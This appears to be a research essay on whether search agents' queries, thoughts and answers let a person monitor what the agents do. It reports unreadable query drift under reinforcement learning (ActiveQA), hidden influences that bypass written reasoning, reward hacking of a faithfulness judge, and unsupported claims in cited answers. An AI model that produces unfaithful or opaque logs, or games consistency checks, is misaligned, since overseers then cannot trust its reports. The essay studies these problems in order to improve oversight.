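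Careful question writing can close most of these routes. Tao and colleagues rewrote the MuSiQue questions with invented names and added complete false trails that lead to other answers. The rate rose to 94.4%, while the models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly. Less careful questions can also bring the problem into a search agent's training. *Dr. Free* (2026) gives examples of machine-written training questions that are labelled as needing two to four steps, although a single passage states the answer. An agent can earn its reward on such questions without making useful later queries.

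### The experience with concept bottlenecks

Researchers in image recognition have tried something similar to readable queries, called concept bottleneck models. Such a model first turns an image $x$ into features that people can understand, $g(x)$, and then predicts the final label, $f(g(x))$, from those features alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) presents one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays from ten features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that feature and get a new grade.

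Replacing two of the ten features with their true values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. As in Qi and colleagues' experiment, the corrections came from an oracle, in this case the dataset's own labels.

Koh and colleagues also found that when they trained $f$ on true features instead of predicted ones, it did better with all ten features corrected and slightly worse with none corrected. This strengthens the suspicion that part of GoldEn Retriever's gain from oracle queries came from the match with its answer model's training data.

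The design depends on $f$ having no other access to the image. Koh and colleagues warn that adding a direct connection from the image to the grade prevents a person from cleanly correcting a single feature, because the connection may carry information about the same feature. Search agents have such a connection by default, because the model that writes the answer has access to the question and its own parametric memory.

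Later work found that information gets through even without a direct connection. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two features only: whether it was a four and whether it was a five. None of their images showed a four or a five, so the features should have been useless and the accuracy 50%, but it was 69%. The model passed on each feature as a probability, and how much an image resembles a four reveals something about which other digit it is. Researchers call this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes it as a threat to both understanding and correcting the model. Passing on only yes or no limits how much information gets through, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no features can carry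 more than people expect.

A text query is more like a yes-or-no feature than a probability, and the search engine is a separate program that only matches any hidden signals in the query against documents. In GoldEn Retriever, the answer model never receives the queries, so hidden information could reach it only through the choice of documents. In Search-R1, the same model writes the queries and later rereads them along with the question. The query limits what the model can learn from the document collection, but not what else it can use.

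*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful when the list of features is incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognize reptiles from a list without "scales" needs to get that information some other way. Such a model can still respond well to corrections if its training includes them. Similarly, a search agent can use its parametric memory when the collection lacks a page. That agent could be easy to steer even if its log explains only part of its answers.

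### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

One way to narrow the bypass is to hide the whole question from the model while it answers the parts. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) call this factored decomposition in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. The model first breaks the question into sub-questions. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, it asks separately when each band formed. It then answers each sub-question in a fresh context, without the original question or the other sub-questions, and can use the answers to write more sub-questions. Finally, it answers the original question, given all the sub-questions and their answers.

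They compared this with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a version that writes the same kind of sub-questions but answers everything in one context. The model was an early Anthropic one with the same base as Claude 1.3, and the results are averages over four multiple-choice question sets.

| | Step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
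| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

In the mistake test, the researchers had a model corrupt one step, regenerated the steps after it, and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed about three times as often with sub-questions, which suggests that it depended more on the written steps. The last row is more relevant to search agents. When the sub-questions shared one context, the user's suggestion swayed the model even more than it did with ordinary reasoning, and the written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Using separate contexts reduced the effect by more than half. So breaking a question into readable parts doesn't by itself prevent influences that bypass the written reasoning,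 and most search agents, including Search-R1, write all their queries in one context.

The experiment involved no search, and the model answered the sub-questions from memory. Separate contexts keep the full question from influencing each sub-answer. But the last stage still includes the full question, and the model could often answer it without the sub-questions and their answers. On the yes-or-no HotpotQA questions in the study, it got 77% right with no reasoning or examples, compared with about 50% for guessing. Separate contexts also lowered accuracy by about four points, perhaps partly because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own.

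Newer tests have been less encouraging. Luo, Nahian and colleagues argue in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) that a hidden influence can shape the choice of sub-questions, because the model still sees the full question when it chooses them. They rebuilt the method for three recent open models and questions designed to bring out social bias. Their main measure is the correlation between how much each detail in a question affects the answer and how often the explanation cites that detail as an influence. It rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.73 to 0.78 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.62 to 0.72 for Gemma-4-12B. The method may still help, but the error ranges overlap too widely for these results to show it.

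Jia and colleagues instead change the training. In one version, they prevent the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the model's weights are being updated, so that training favours answers that depend on the written reasoning. In tests on arithmetic, code repair and mathematics, their methods made shortcuts more visible in what the models wrote. A search agent could be trained similarly, with the answer drawing directly only on the retrieved documents and the thoughts about them. But this would block only the text of the question, not parametric memory, which is in the same weights the model needs to read the documents.

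## Can a person read the queries and tell what the system is doing?

The argument so far assumes that a person can understand the queries. This was a fairly safe assumption for GoldEn Retriever, which copied its queries from text that people had written. It is less safe for a language model that composes its own queries and learns from an outcome reward, because a clear query and a garbled one earn the same reward if they lead to the same answer.

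### A question rewriter that stopped writing questions

The clearest case of garbled queries is ActiveQA, which Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) built at Google and presented in *Ask the Right Questions*. It takes a clue from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, rewrites it, and sends the rewrite to a separate question-answering model called BiDAF. BiDAF also receives snippets from Google's results for the original clue, and marks a span in them as its answer. ActiveQA has no access to BiDAF's inner workings, so it can get better answers only by rewording what it sends.

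One clue is "Gandhi was deeply influenced by this count who wrote 'War and Peace'". The dataset leaves out capital letters and common words, so the rewriter receives "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". Buck and colleagues first trained the rewriter as a translation model, using United Nations documents and then pairs of English questions with similar meanings. At that stage it turned the clue into "Who influenced count wrote war?" This reverses who influenced whom, but it is recognizably a question. After 100,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the rewrite was "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

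The same researchers then studied the language of the rewriter's queries for about 12,000 clues in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018). The table combines results from both papers.

| | Clue as the dataset gives it | Rewrite before reinforcement learning | Rewrite after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 9.6 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
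| Average number of times each word appears | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.2 |
| Answer F1 on the test set | 34.6 | 31.0 | 36.8 |
| Similarity to human paraphrases (BLEU) | – | 11.4 | 8.6 |

The last row comes from a separate test on image captions, where a higher score means the rewriter's paraphrases were closer to people's. Reinforcement learning improved the answers but made the paraphrases worse. Afterward, 99.8% of the rewrites began with "What is name", compared with only nine rewrites before and none of the original clues. Buck and colleagues call this puzzling and suggest that it may be because nearly all the answers are names of something.

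The reason the wording could change so much is visible in the quantity that training maximized:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q_0)}\big[R(f(q))\big]$$

Here $q_0$ is the original clue, $\pi$ is the rewriter, and $q$ is one of its rewrites. BiDAF's answer to the rewrite is $f(q)$, and $R$ is the F1 score of that answer. The rewrite affects the reward only through the answer, so the reward favors English only where it improves BiDAF's answer.

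BiDAF apparently didn't need well-formed English. Buck and colleagues suspect that it mostly matched patterns in the clue with patterns in the snippets. Repeating "gandhi" gives it more chances to find a match, and changing "influenced" to "influence" may help it match other forms of the word. BiDAF also processes words letter by letter, which may be why the rewriter sometimes made up words, such as "densey" for "dense". In effect, the rewriter learned techniques similar to those search engines have long used, such as giving more weight to informative words and ignoring word endings.

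BiDAF could get some answers right even without a meaningful question, because it had learned what a likely answer looks like. The rewriter could therefore earn some reward by sending it the same nonsense for every clue. Buck and colleagues had to add a reward for variety to the training objective, which usually prevented this.

Some of these rewrites tell a reader more than others. The Gandhi rewrite shows the topic but drops the words "count" and "war", so a reader would struggle to tell that the question asks for a writer. Another clue says that the Cleveland Peninsula is northwest of Ketchikan "in this state", and its rewrite is "What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state?" This one is easier to interpret because the repeated "state" points to the kind of answer the system needs. Buck and colleagues call the rewriter's habits "somewhat interpretable", which seems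 fair for a reader who knows that repetition works as emphasis. But they learned that from statistics on thousands of rewrites, and someone with a single log would have to guess.

A person can't make sense of some of the rewrites. The full system writes 20 versions of each clue and uses another neural network to pick the best answer, which raises F1 to 45.6. For a clue that lists Tess Ocean, Tinker Bell and Charlotte the Spider, the version the system picked ends with "contain hump around the world winter au to finish au de mon moist".

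There are good reasons not to generalize too far from ActiveQA. It never writes a query based on what an earlier one returned, and its rewrites go to an answering model that already has its snippets, so they don't affect which documents get read. The rewriter was also small and weak at English to begin with. An early version turned a question about the date of Super Bowl 50 into "What month and year goes back to the morning and year?" Its training didn't penalize drifting from the original model's way of writing, whereas Search-R1's does so lightly. The keyword-like clues it received don't explain how it wrote after reinforcement learning, though, because before that training it turned the same clues into mostly well-formed questions.

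### Do today's search agents write like this?

Recent research on drifting language has concentrated on reasoning text, where the problem is well known. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), the drift of a model $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is large when people would often write things that the model considers very unlikely. Sullivan and Koller prove that an outcome reward puts no upper limit on this drift, because the reasoning can change in any way at all while the answers stay just as good. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit it.

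Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. This doesn't prove that keeping reasoning readable reduces accuracy, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that becomes more certain of the right answer than people are counts as drifting, even if its reasoning text is exactly as before. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this but reply that if the old reasoning now leads to new answers, its meaning has changed. That may be so, but it doesn't show that a model has to write less readable text to score well. They have not yet tested the theorem in an experiment.

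Sullivan and Koller tested whether drift happens in practice. They trained three small models on grade-school maths problems, either by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward or by imitation of worked solutions. Then they cut each model's reasoning off at various points and asked other models to guess what answer it would give, without showing them the problem. For the Llama and Gemma models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation. For the Qwen model, there was almost no difference. They think this is because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its first answer, while the other two had to discover new behaviour.

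If they are right, queries may be fairly safe, since a large language model already knows how to write a search query before anyone trains it as an agent. A query also has to work in a search engine that doesn't change during training, whereas a thought only has to be useful to the model that wrote it. A model could gradually come to use "Armada" to mean something else in its thoughts and nothing would correct it, but if it did the same in a query, the search engine would still return pages about armadas.

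However, the search engine does more to preserve the meanings of words than to preserve grammar. BiDAF also stayed fixed during training, and it worked well with garbled questions. BM25 ignores word order, so writing in sentences doesn't help an agent that uses it. Dense retrievers are trained on text that people wrote and probably work best with queries that resemble it.

No published study seems to have measured how natural a modern search agent's queries are before and after reinforcement learning, as Buck and colleagues did for ActiveQA. The closest is *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents' queries with the questions people gave them. The agents were two versions of Search-R1, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a similar 3-billion-parameter agent called AutoRefine. The questions came from HotpotQA, Microsoft's search logs and a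 set of open-ended research questions.

The agents write quite well by these measures. A spellchecker found mistakes in about 5% of their queries, compared with 16% of the human ones. Question words such as "who" and "why" were 25% to 50% less common, so the agents are more likely to write phrases like "Curious fragrance information" than full questions. The queries were also short. On HotpotQA, the larger Search-R1 agent's queries averaged about eight words, compared with almost 16 for the original questions.

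Only 21% to 43% of the different words in the agents' queries occurred exactly once, compared with 62% to 78% for the human questions. This measure probably counts words across many queries, so an agent that tries several similar searches for the same question would score low even if none of its queries repeated a word the way "gandhi gandhi" does. Pezzuti and colleagues show that these agents rarely misspell words, but a spellchecker that catches "densey" would still accept "peace peace". Their results therefore don't show how many of the queries make sense.

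*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), a privacy study in which researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to search for documents, includes a few queries from before and after training. Before training, the model wrote "MediConn Solutions stringent password management policy introduction year". After training, it wrote "MediConn Solutions password policy launch year security announcement" for the same question. Both are easy to follow, although the model was rewarded for finding and choosing the right documents and not for readability. This suggests that training of this kind doesn't always make queries hard to read, but the evidence is weak because the researchers picked only three sets of questions to print.

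Keyword-like queries aren't necessarily a sign of drift. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) says its agent's search tool "issues a keyword query", and an agent given such a tool has good reason to leave out small words. A reader can understand "McComb, Mississippi location" nearly as easily as a full question.

### Making emphasis explicit with search operators

Giving the agent a small set of commands with fixed meanings can keep its queries readable. Adolphs, Boerschinger and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Search Engines with Interactive Agents*, trained agents to refine a question with operators like those many search engines offer. A plus sign requires a word to appear, a minus sign excludes pages that contain it, and a boost multiplies a word's weight in BM25. For the question "who is the green guy from sesame street", an agent can require the word "muppet" to appear in the text of the page.

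ActiveQA had to repeat "gandhi" to emphasize it. With a boost, an agent can instead double the word's weight, and the reader can see exactly what it did. The agents also keep the original question at the front of every query and only add to it, so the reader can always see what was asked. The agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses from a fixed grammar and can only use words that occur in the question, the results or the search index, so it is unlikely to produce a non-word like "densey". It ended up using only one command, a boost of two. A larger agent, trained to imitate example sessions, did better. Together, the agents put a passage with the answer in first place for 54.3% of questions, about the same as the 52.5% that Adolphs and colleagues report for a well-known dense retriever.

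The operators show what a query does, but not always why. One agent was asked who averaged the most points in college basketball history. It boosted "scorer", which makes sense, but gave even more weight to "per" and "3". "Per" might stand for "points per game", but the reason for "3" is unclear. These boosts brought up a page that mentions the high scorer Pete Maravich. The agent then required "maravich" to appear, which led to the right answer. The purpose of that last step is as clear as that of "Shirley Temple" in the *Kiss and Tell* question.

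The example sessions are part of the explanation. A program built them by trying up to 100 words with each operator and keeping whichever refinement improved the results most. It had access to the correct answer and, like the program that generated GoldEn Retriever's training queries, did not check whether a word made sense.

### What a readable query leaves out

A reader can understand every word of a query and still learn little from it. For example, one agent looking for a composer searched for "Backroom studio early 2010s euphoric". Chen and colleagues argue that such queries don't fully specify what the agent needs, so their retriever, AgentIR, also uses the agent's latest thought.

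They also gave that query, without the thought, to a language model that expands short queries. The model misread "backroom studio" as the name of a company and made up a Los Angeles location for it. A person with only the query might well make a similar mistake. With this model and a retriever designed to go with it, the agent answered 31.1% of the benchmark's questions correctly, fewer than with plain BM25.

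AgentIR's tests give a rough idea of how much information is missing from the queries. With an ordinary dense retriever, the agent answered 48.7% of the questions correctly. Training that retriever on queries written by agents raised this to 59.4%, with the query still its only input. Adding the agent's thought to the input raised it to 66.3%. Two other agents gained similar amounts from the thought, about seven or eight points. So for the first agent, more than half of the improvement came from handling the query better, but the thought contained useful information that the query didn't.

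Other additions to the query also helped, but less. The agent reached 63.3% with a version trained to read the original question along with the query, and 63.1% with one trained to read the query and all the earlier queries. Much of what a single query leaves out is therefore in other parts of the log. The thought is probably the most useful part because the agent tends to use it to sum up what it has found and drop wrong guesses. In the composer example, the agent had earlier considered Jesper Kyd, but its summary no longer mentioned him once it had found the right artist.

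A guess like "progressive house" helps the retriever if it is right, but it may not help a person see how the agent came to write the query. Still, the advice to read a query alongside the question and the thought that came before it seems sound, because they make the query much easier to understand.

AgentIR includes the thought in the search request, so someone who saves only the queries and runs them again could get different documents, even if the index hasn't changed.

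### Reconstructing the question from the queries

*MosaicLeaks* comes close to testing how much a set of queries reveals. Gurung and colleagues wanted to know whether a company's research agent would reveal the company's secrets to someone who could see its web searches, such as a search provider. They needed an adversary who tries to work out what the agent is doing from its queries alone, as a person reading a query log must.

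They wrote 1,001 tasks, most of which combine an invented company's private documents with public web pages. Each task is a chain of short questions, in which the answer to one becomes part of the next. In one example, the agent must find how much a grocery chain's online traffic grew in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in a private document. The agent must then search the web to answer a question about something else that was 15%.

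The adversary is a language model that receives the agent's web queries in order, but not the thoughts, the documents, the searches of private files or the answers. It guesses what the agent is researching, with up to twice as many guesses as there are questions in the chain. Another language model compares the guesses with the real questions and scores them from 1 to 5, and the adversary succeeds if its score is high enough. For six models without extra training, the adversary succeeded in 25% to 54% of runs.

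The queries also revealed things that the adversary had never seen. In the grocery example, two queries are about the chain's traffic growth and a later one contains "15%". Together they suggest that the agent found the figure and went on to its next search, though each query looks harmless alone. When Gurung and colleagues gave the adversary a list of questions about the private documents, it got at least one answer exactly right in 6% to 22% of runs. This supports the best case for readable queries, in which a reader can infer what the agent has just learned from a new name or number in a query.

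A more capable reader seems to recover much more information from the same queries. Gurung and colleagues repeated the test on 100 tasks with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, as both adversary and judge. The table shows results for three versions of the Qwen model: the original, one trained to do the tasks well, and one trained to do so without leaking. The figures for web queries and task success are averages over the full test set.

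| | Original model | Trained for the tasks | Trained for the tasks and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain answered correctly | 48.7% | 59.3% | 58.1% |
| Web queries per task | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Research questions recovered, weaker adversary and judge | 51.3% | 71.0% | 19.0% |
| Research questions recovered, Opus 4.7 as both | 96.3% | 99.0% | 75.7% |

The jump from 51.3% to 96.3% may be partly due to a more generous judge, since Opus replaced both models at once. On the private facts, where the judge has a short correct answer to compare with, the two pairs of models gave almost the same result for the original agent, 19% and 18%. The true rate at which a good reader could recover the research questions may be between 51.3% and 96.3%, but is probably well above half.

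That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor an agent through its queries, but the test makes the queries easier to interpret. The agent receives the questions one at a time, so a query is often little more than a rewording of the current question. Gurung and colleagues also kept only questions that led a model to put the previous answer into its web queries, which makes the logs unusually revealing. A person might also do worse than the adversary, which is a language model that can make several guesses.

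Even a perfect score would show only that a reader can tell what the agent was looking for. The adversary doesn't have to work out why the agent chose a query or whether it used the results.

Training for the tasks made the queries more revealing, though perhaps mainly because there were more of them. Training for privacy made them much less revealing, with little loss of accuracy. The share of queries that named the company fell from 43% to 17%, and the share that included a percentage fell from 17% to 5%. A typical query after privacy training was "impact of password policy changes on unauthorized access attempts in healthcare IT systems". This is arguably better English than the keyword strings the original model wrote, but it doesn't show whose policy the search is about.

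So the clues that make queries useful to an overseer also expose the user to anyone else who sees them. A company can reduce this conflict by keeping a full record of the agent's thoughts and documents for itself and sending vague queries outside. But its staff would then learn less from the queries and have to rely more on the thoughts. If software instead deleted all names from the web queries, without retraining the model, the company's log would still contain the agent's original wording. For the original model, deleting names cut the share of runs that leaked private information from 34.0% to 3.8%, but it also lowered task success from 48.7% to 42.5%.

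### How many queries there are to read

When GoldEn Retriever made two searches per question, a person could easily check both. The number is now often much larger.

| Agent and task | Searches per question |
|---|---|
| Search-R1 with 7 billion parameters, HotpotQA | 1.7 on average |
| The same agent, open-ended research questions | 2.2 on average |
| Task-trained Qwen model in *MosaicLeaks* | 12.9 on average, including private files |
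| Three agents with various retrievers, very hard web questions | 24 to 42 on average |

The first two rows come from Pezzuti and colleagues, and the last from the tests of AgentIR. Agents can search even more during training. Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that a single training run on one research question often requires hundreds of searches. They also found that training with a weaker retriever made their agent search more persistently and answer more accurately on the live web, so developers may have reason to encourage long runs.

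Averages can hide how much the number of queries varies between runs. The smaller Search-R1 agent made fewer than 300 searches for about 7,400 HotpotQA questions, so in most runs there was no query to read. But on one research question it went through 186 rounds. An agent can keep searching well past the two or three rephrasings after which people usually give up.

Long runs are often repetitive. Pezzuti and colleagues found that agents add or remove a few words only in the early rounds. Later they tend to alternate between a very different query and an exact copy of an old one, and from the third round on they sometimes send the same query twice in a row. A reader learns more from the sequence here than from any single query. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search is probably stuck, and anyone can see this without understanding the topic.

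A person who wants to know more than that has to read a lot. Thirty queries would fit on a page, but many make sense only in light of the earlier steps. The "backroom studio" query, for example, was the eighth step of its run. To check what the agent learned, the reader also needs the documents. In the AgentIR tests, each search returns five snippets of up to 512 tokens (word pieces), so 30 searches for a single question could produce about 77,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel.

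Few people will read that much for one answer. Software could help by grouping similar queries and marking where a new name first appears. A language model could also summarize the whole run, and the *MosaicLeaks* adversary suggests it would be good at working out what the agent was trying to find. But the summary would be another explanation that might be plausible without being faithful, and checking it would require going back to the queries and documents.

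## Do the thoughts, queries and answers in a run agree with one another?

A query is often easier to understand next to the thought that came before it, but only if the two match. An agent could write that it needs a composer's name and then search for a recording studio, or retrieve a page that names the composer and then write that it found nothing. Such mismatches can be found in a saved log without running the agent again. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Xu, Wu and colleagues developed three scores based on this idea, applied them to Search-R1 and two other kinds of search agent, and then used them as rewards in a training method called VERITAS.

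### Three links in a run

Think-search faithfulness requires each query to be a "direct and necessary consequence" of a gap in the agent's knowledge that the preceding thought raised. For example, if an agent writes that it needs to know where Britney Spears was born and then searches for "Britney Spears birthplace", the query passes.

Information-think faithfulness means that the thought following a retrieval is a valid summary of the retrieved documents or a valid conclusion from them. Think-answer faithfulness means that the last thought entails the answer.

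Xu and colleagues score think-search and information-think by showing each pair of texts to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asking for a yes or no. Because this is slow and expensive, they also use cheaper scorers. They score think-search with an entailment model, a neural network trained to tell whether one text follows from another, and information-think with a smaller language model that they trained to imitate Claude's judgements. For think-answer, software checks whether the answer appears word for word in the last thought.

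These tests are looser than the definitions. Under the instructions for information-think, a thought passes if it "considers" the documents, even if it misreads them. The word-for-word check would pass the answer "McComb" after a thought that rules McComb out. It would also fail a correct answer if the thought expressed it in other words.

In one of the printed runs, Search-R1 has to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. Its first search returns a page about the banker Walter Sachs, the son of Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent discusses Walter Sachs and then writes that there is no information about Goldman's husband. Xu and colleagues reasonably present this as a failure of information-think faithfulness, but the thought does consider the page, so a judge following the instructions could pass it. The agent then announces "a different approach" and sends the same query again.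 Xu and colleagues nevertheless cite this run as an example of good think-search faithfulness. The final answer is "partner", which was the son's position at Goldman Sachs.

### How well the texts match

The table gives HotpotQA figures from Xu and colleagues' comparisons of published agents, with Claude as the judge. DeSA is an agent trained separately on searching and answering.

| Agent | Exact match | Information-think | Think-search |
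|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 43.3% | 56.4% | 81.7% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 23.6% | 82.7% |
| ReSearch, 7 billion parameters | 40.6% | 58.6% | 80.8% |
| DeSA, 3 billion parameters | 35.2% | 8.1% | 36.1% |
| DeSA, 7 billion parameters | 42.4% | 16.0% | 25.6% |

Search-R1's queries mostly fit its thoughts, with a think-search score of 93.5% in the same comparison on Natural Questions, where most questions need only one step. Its thoughts fit the documents much less often.

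This result is encouraging for people who read queries, though perhaps less so than it looks. Before the first search, the thought and the query both tend to restate the question, so they would match even if the thought had no effect on the query. Pairing each query with a thought from a different run on the same question would help check this. If the judge still marked most pairs as matching, the score would be very weak evidence that the thought affects the query. Xu and colleagues don't report such a test.

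They write that all the agents they evaluated have high think-search faithfulness, but in their own table the larger DeSA agent scores 25.6%. They explain low scores in general by saying that the agent often writes no reasoning about its next query, which they don't count as unfaithful. If that also explains DeSA's score, its queries are unexplained but not misleading. Either way, DeSA answers nearly as many questions correctly as Search-R1 does, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the thoughts and queries agree.

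The format reward, which gives an agent credit for putting its thoughts, queries and answer in the right kinds of block, is a similar case. On Natural Questions, the agent with this reward had a slightly higher exact match score than the agent without it (48.8% against 48.0%), but a much lower information-think score (24.1% against 68.5%). Xu and colleagues read its runs and found that it often went straight from the documents to what it needed to look up next, without commenting on what it had just read. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer. In their later table of retrained agents, its last thought contained the answer 15.0% of the time on average, against 80.8% for ordinary Search-R1.

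This agent may have remembered the answers, or it may have used the documents without writing about them, since they were still in its context when it answered. The information-think score is low in both cases, so a reader can't use it to tell which happened.

The scores also depend on the scorer. Search-R1's information-think score on HotpotQA is 56.4% in the comparison of published agents, 61.4% in the table of retrained agents, and 67.3% in the first version of the paper. Differences between agents are therefore meaningful only within one table.

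### How two scorers can agree 94.7% of the time and still disagree

The cheap scorers are useful only if they reach the same verdicts as Claude. For Search-R1's queries on Natural Questions, Claude and the entailment model agreed 94.7% of the time, which sounds excellent. However, Xu and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce, and here it was only 0.058. The formula is

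$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the scorers agreed, and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed if each had handed out its usual share of yeses at random.

Suppose that the entailment model and Claude each approve 971 of 1,000 queries. If they picked those queries at random, they would still agree about 94.4% of the time, so an agreement of 94.7% is barely better than chance. Each rejects 29 queries, but the two have only two or three of these in common. Someone who used the entailment model to find bad queries would mostly find ones that Claude approved.

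Xu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to an imbalance between yeses and noes. Such an imbalance can lower kappa even when agreement is high, but it doesn't fully account for the published figures. According to the same table, Claude approved 93.5% of the queries and the entailment model approved 95.1%. At those rates, 94.7% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.51, and both scorers would reject the same query around 30 times per 1,000. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different samples.

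Imbalance can't explain the low kappa of 0.048 for the smaller DeSA agent on HotpotQA. Claude approved 36.1% of the agent's queries, the entailment model approved 63.6%, and the two agreed on only 48.8%. At least one of these scorers must be a poor measure of whether this agent's queries follow from its thoughts.

### Training agents to be consistent

VERITAS adds the scores to the outcome reward that Search-R1 already uses. In the full version, the reward for a run is

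$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}} + 0\cdot R_{\text{think-search}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues gave think-search zero weight because the agents already scored well on it, because the Search-R1 runs they read showed the agent reasoning about what it needed before each query, and because one term fewer makes expensive training simpler. That seems fair for Search-R1, the agent they were retraining, but it would be a bad choice for DeSA.

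The paper compares versions of the agent trained with one or both of the consistency rewards. The version with only the information-think reward was the most accurate. The table shows averages over seven datasets, taken from the paper's tables of retrained agents.

| | Search-R1 | Reward added from the start | Reward phased in later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 43.1% | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| Information-think | 60.8% | 76.6% | 69.7% |

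The gain in accuracy is small but seems real, since three repeat runs of the phased-in version scored between 44.2% and 44.6%. The gain in consistency is less certain because the model that scored the retrained agents also supplied the rewards in their training. Its judgements matched those of one of the paper's authors on 91 of 100 examples, but an agent in training can learn to exploit the cases it gets wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that they used a different judge for the published agents, but that doesn't rule out this problem in the retrained ones.

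The improvement also varied by dataset. Information-think rose from 76.2% to 93.3% on Natural Questions but only from 34.9% to 35.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, a multi-hop dataset. Training did not reward think-search, the link that matters most to someone reading the queries. Its average stayed at about 84%, but it fell from 95.0% to 85.5% on Natural Questions.

Xu and colleagues say that the agent trained with the consistency reward from the start was reward hacking, meaning that it learned to score well without doing the job well. To avoid this, they trained only on correct answers for the first pass through the data and then gradually introduced the consistency reward. The agent given the reward from the start varied its behaviour less and ended up less accurate than the phased-in version. They don't show what the hacking looked like in a log. An agent could start every thought with "Based on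 the search results" to satisfy a judge that checks only whether the thought "considers" the documents. But this agent may simply have written about the documents more faithfully and explored less. It was about as accurate as Search-R1 and scored much higher on information-think, so someone who values readable logs over one point of accuracy might prefer it.

The consistency rewards are tiny compared with the reward for a right answer. A correct run with thoughts that ignore the documents still earns 1 out of a possible 1.07. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, took a stricter approach with a medical search agent that has to list the claims behind its answer and cite a document for each. An entailment model compares each claim with its citations, and if any claim fails, the agent gets no credit for a correct answer:

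$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + \text{smaller terms}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is the credit for a correct answer, and the factor after it is 1 if all the claims pass and 0 otherwise.

An agent can give the right answer and still make claims its sources don't support, which is the problem Chen and colleagues wanted to fix. In their example, an agent recommends the right heart drug but gives its reduction in events as 38%, a figure from memory, when the trial it cites found 14%. When they trained their agent with only an outcome reward, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A language-model judge's rating of the text's internal consistency also rose, from 3.42 to 4.20 out of 5. A reviewer who checked only for contradictions would therefore have thought the agent was improving, even as its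 claims became less reliable.

With the stricter reward, the rate of unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. When Chen and colleagues kept the reward for supported claims but no longer made credit for the answer depend on it, the rate of unsupported claims was 12.8%. They caution that their method can make an agent's claims match the evidence but can't ensure that the evidence influenced its decision. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes similar rewards for agreement among a plan, reasoning, citations and answer, but its model is given documents and writes no queries.

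There is some evidence that teaching an agent good reasoning habits changes what it does as well as what it writes. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) had small models imitate runs with four habits, such as checking facts against several sources and correcting earlier mistakes, before training them with an outcome reward. Imitating runs that showed all four habits but ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as imitating runs that ended in a right one. The wrong-answer runs were also long, averaging 7.6 steps against 3.9 for an ordinary selection of correct runs, so the models may have benefited partly from learning to keep searching.

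### Can the thoughts themselves be wrong about the model?

All these scores compare one text with another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robot control, calls this "behavioral" faithfulness, which people can assess from the recorded text alone. "Mechanistic" faithfulness requires the written steps to help cause the action, and checking it means changing a step to see what happens.

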